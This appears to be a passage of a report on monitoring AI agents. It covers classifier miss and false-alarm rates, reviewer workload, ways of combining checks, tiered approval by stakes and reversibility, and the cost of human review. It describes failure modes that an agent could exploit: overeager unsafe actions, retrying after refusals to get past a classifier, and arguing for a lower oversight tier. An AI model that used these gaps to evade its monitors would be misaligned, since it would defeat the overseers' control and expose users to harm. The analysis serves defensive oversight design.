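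Another defence, repeating the user's instructions around untrusted text, reduced successful prompt injections from 16.6% to 10.9% but made no difference to unsafe planning (84.4%). Reminding an agent of its task can help if something is trying to divert it, but not if the agent is already pursuing the right task in a dangerous way.

Technical mistakes also tend to become visible later in a run than prompt injections do. When Vanguard had only the first half of each run, prompt injections succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% when it had the full run. Unsafe plans got through 27.9% of the time, compared with 7.5%. Many planning errors depend on a detail that appears only near the end, so a check immediately before the action is especially useful for catching them.

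OpenAI's figures for Auto-review show a similar pattern. It missed 0.7% of serious prompt injections and 9.7% of overeager actions. An overeager action often looks like ordinary work, so giving the reviewer a missing fact, such as who owns a file, may help more than adding another reviewer that lacks the same fact.

There is less evidence on harmful users, and none of these four sets isolates them. If one check already compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes, a second check that does the same will add little protection against harmful users. A check on the account's history uses different evidence, so it should add more.

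### A day of alerts

A hypothetical agent takes 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier has the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode in March, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. The classifier would catch 83 dangerous actions, miss 17, and flag about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

If a person spends three minutes on each of these 483 alerts, the reviews take about 24 hours of work a day, enough to occupy four people for six hours each. About five alerts in six are false. If only 10 actions a day were dangerous, the workload would hardly change, but one alert in 50 would be real, so reviewers would have more reason to expect the next one to be false.

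Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the review work to about nine hours, while cutting the miss rate to zero would add less than an hour. The time spent reviewing alerts therefore depends almost entirely on false alarms and very little on the misses that cause the damage.

These reviews don't catch the 17 missed actions, because no reviewer sees them. To find them, people would have to examine what the classifier passed, and checking all of it would take almost 5,000 hours a day.

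### Who can block

If the operator adds a second check with the same error rates, it can block an action when either check flags it, or only when both do. The table shows the results for one day, assuming the correlation between the two checks is the same for misses as for false alarms.

| Arrangement | Correlation | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One check | – | 17 | 400 |
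| Either can block | 0 | 3 | 798 |
| Either can block | 0.5 | 10 | 599 |
| Both must agree | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Both must agree | 0.5 | 24 | 201 |

If an action is blocked only when two checks both flag it, a harmful action goes through whenever either check misses it. Adding the second check therefore reduces protection unless it catches every harmful action that the first one catches. In return, far fewer harmless actions are blocked. Claude Code's two-stage classifier is deliberately designed around this tradeoff, with a slower stage that sees only what the fast stage flags.

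The same applies when a person must confirm every block. In Anthropic's study, requiring a tester to confirm the classifier's decisions would have stopped only the 137 commands that both caught. The other 916 would have run, slightly more than if the testers had worked alone. People would probably do better if they knew that a classifier had flagged the command, but they would have to catch nearly everything to avoid making the system less safe.

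Protection also depends on whether the action waits for an answer. If it runs unless someone confirms the block in time, any late answer lets it through, whereas an action that stays blocked until someone releases it can do harm only if the release is a mistake. Letting people release blocked actions makes sense when false alarms are disruptive and a mistake is easy to repair. For a payment to an unknown account, the operator could instead require a corrected request, or approval from someone other than the person who wants the payment.

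Letting either check block an action gives more protection but also blocks more harmless actions, and how many more depends partly on the correlation (r) between the two checks. At r = 0.5, the added check catches 7 more dangerous actions a day and blocks 199 more harmless ones, or about 28 for each extra catch. That may be reasonable for outgoing files but not for routine edits that the user can undo.

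### What happens after a refusal

The calculation treats each action separately, but an agent can try again after a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating the same command would probably bring the same refusal, so the real figure could be much lower. But an agent that learns from each refusal could do better than 43%, so the limit on repeated refusals is part of the protection.

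Old logs cannot fully show how a stricter check would perform. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the old system let every action run, its logs contain no refusals, so they don't show what the agent would do after one. In the paper's example, a new check would have stopped a run at its third action. If the log records only that the run caused harm, we can't tell whether the harm came before the stop or whether the stop would have prevented it.

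In an experiment with agents in a command-line sandbox, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either of two checks that allowed retries was acceptable. The researchers then restored saved copies of the sandbox at the points where each check would have refused an action, and ran the agents only from there. This led to the same decisions as live testing and used half the agent calls that a suitably sized live test would have needed. To use this method, an operator has to save those states and record when harm occurs before proposing the change.

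Zhao and colleagues tested this in a sandbox where they could restore everything the agent used. Restoring everything would be harder for an agent that emails customers, because nobody can take back an email once it has arrived.

### The cost of human review

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent, and tokens at 20% to 25%. The Business Times cites the oversight figure in an opinion piece on oversight in banks. McKinsey gives no sample size or method, so the figure is better read as a consultancy's estimate than as a survey result.

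It also covers only variable costs, which rise with the number of tasks, and excludes cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. The share would be lower for an agent that writes code, because writing code uses far more tokens. McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of runs when a bank takes on new customers, but this figure is not a measurement either.

If the estimate is roughly right, halving human review would cut the variable cost by about 36%, while halving the price of tokens would cut it by only about 11%. McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review. Some redesigns are real improvements, such as a clearer form that prevents mistakes, but an operator can also reduce reviews by raising the alert threshold and missing more problems.

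An agent can save money even with expensive review. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams oversee the agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

In the hypothetical system above, 24 hours of review a day at an assumed $50 an hour would cost about $1,200. If the classifier has already blocked the actions, review adds no protection and only releases up to 400 harmless ones, at about $3 each. The Business Times piece argues that banks should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls, but that a checkpoint may still be necessary for accountability even if people rarely intervene. That is a fair reason to keep one, but the bank should not count it as preventing much harm.

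### Assigning actions by stakes and reversibility

People can examine only a small part of an agent's work, so the operator has to choose which part. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) proposes three considerations: stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily someone could undo it), and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions).

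The report treats handling sensitive financial data as high-stakes and scheduling as low-stakes. It treats payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a sandbox as reversible. These examples have no numerical thresholds, so an operator still has to decide, for example, how large a payment must be to need approval.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, turns similar ideas into three levels. Low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement. Medium-risk actions run, but someone is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS also recommends a time limit on each approval request, after which the request goes to another reviewer or falls back to a safe default. AWS sells the software it suggests for this.

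Requiring approval for everything irreversible would be too strict for many agents. Nobody can unsend an email, but a customer-service agent might send thousands of routine ones a day, and its reviewers would soon stop reading them. It seems better to consider stakes and reversibility together:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Fixed limits, a log and occasional audits. Example: editing a draft | Fixed limits and an AI check. Example: a routine email to a known customer |
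| High stakes | Fixed limits, an AI check that can block, and a prompt alert. Example: changing a live website with a tested backup | Fixed limits, an AI check and a person's approval, any of which can block. Example: a large payment to a new account |

Suppose 100 of the hypothetical agent's 100,000 daily actions are high-stakes and hard to reverse, and 10 of these are dangerous. The classifier blocks about eight of the dangerous actions and passes about two. Reviewing the 91 or so high-stakes actions it passes takes a person about four and a half hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to review all the alerts. If she catches 60% of the dangerous actions among them, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment with plainly described actions, she prevents about one serious harm a day.

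If she catches only 5%, as the testers did with the classifier's misses, she prevents one about every eleven days. An operator could test which estimate is closer by planting dangerous requests that the classifier is known to miss, then use the result to decide whether to keep the approval step, improve the information she sees, or replace the approval step with a stricter limit.

Assigning actions to oversight levels can also fail. If an AI model decides which actions are serious enough for a person to review and misses 17% of them, the reviewer never sees those, however careful she is. Software with fixed rules can avoid many such errors by assigning actions according to the tool, the amount and the recipient. AWS recommends enforcing the levels at a gateway before the action runs, so the agent cannot get a lower level by arguing for it.

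Rules of this kind check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of minor actions that together do serious harm. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checks across steps as well as before and during each action, particularly for agents that can take a wide range of actions. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people or miss critical failures. In July 2026, one of its authors, Srikumar, wrote with Nguyen that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale did not yet exist.
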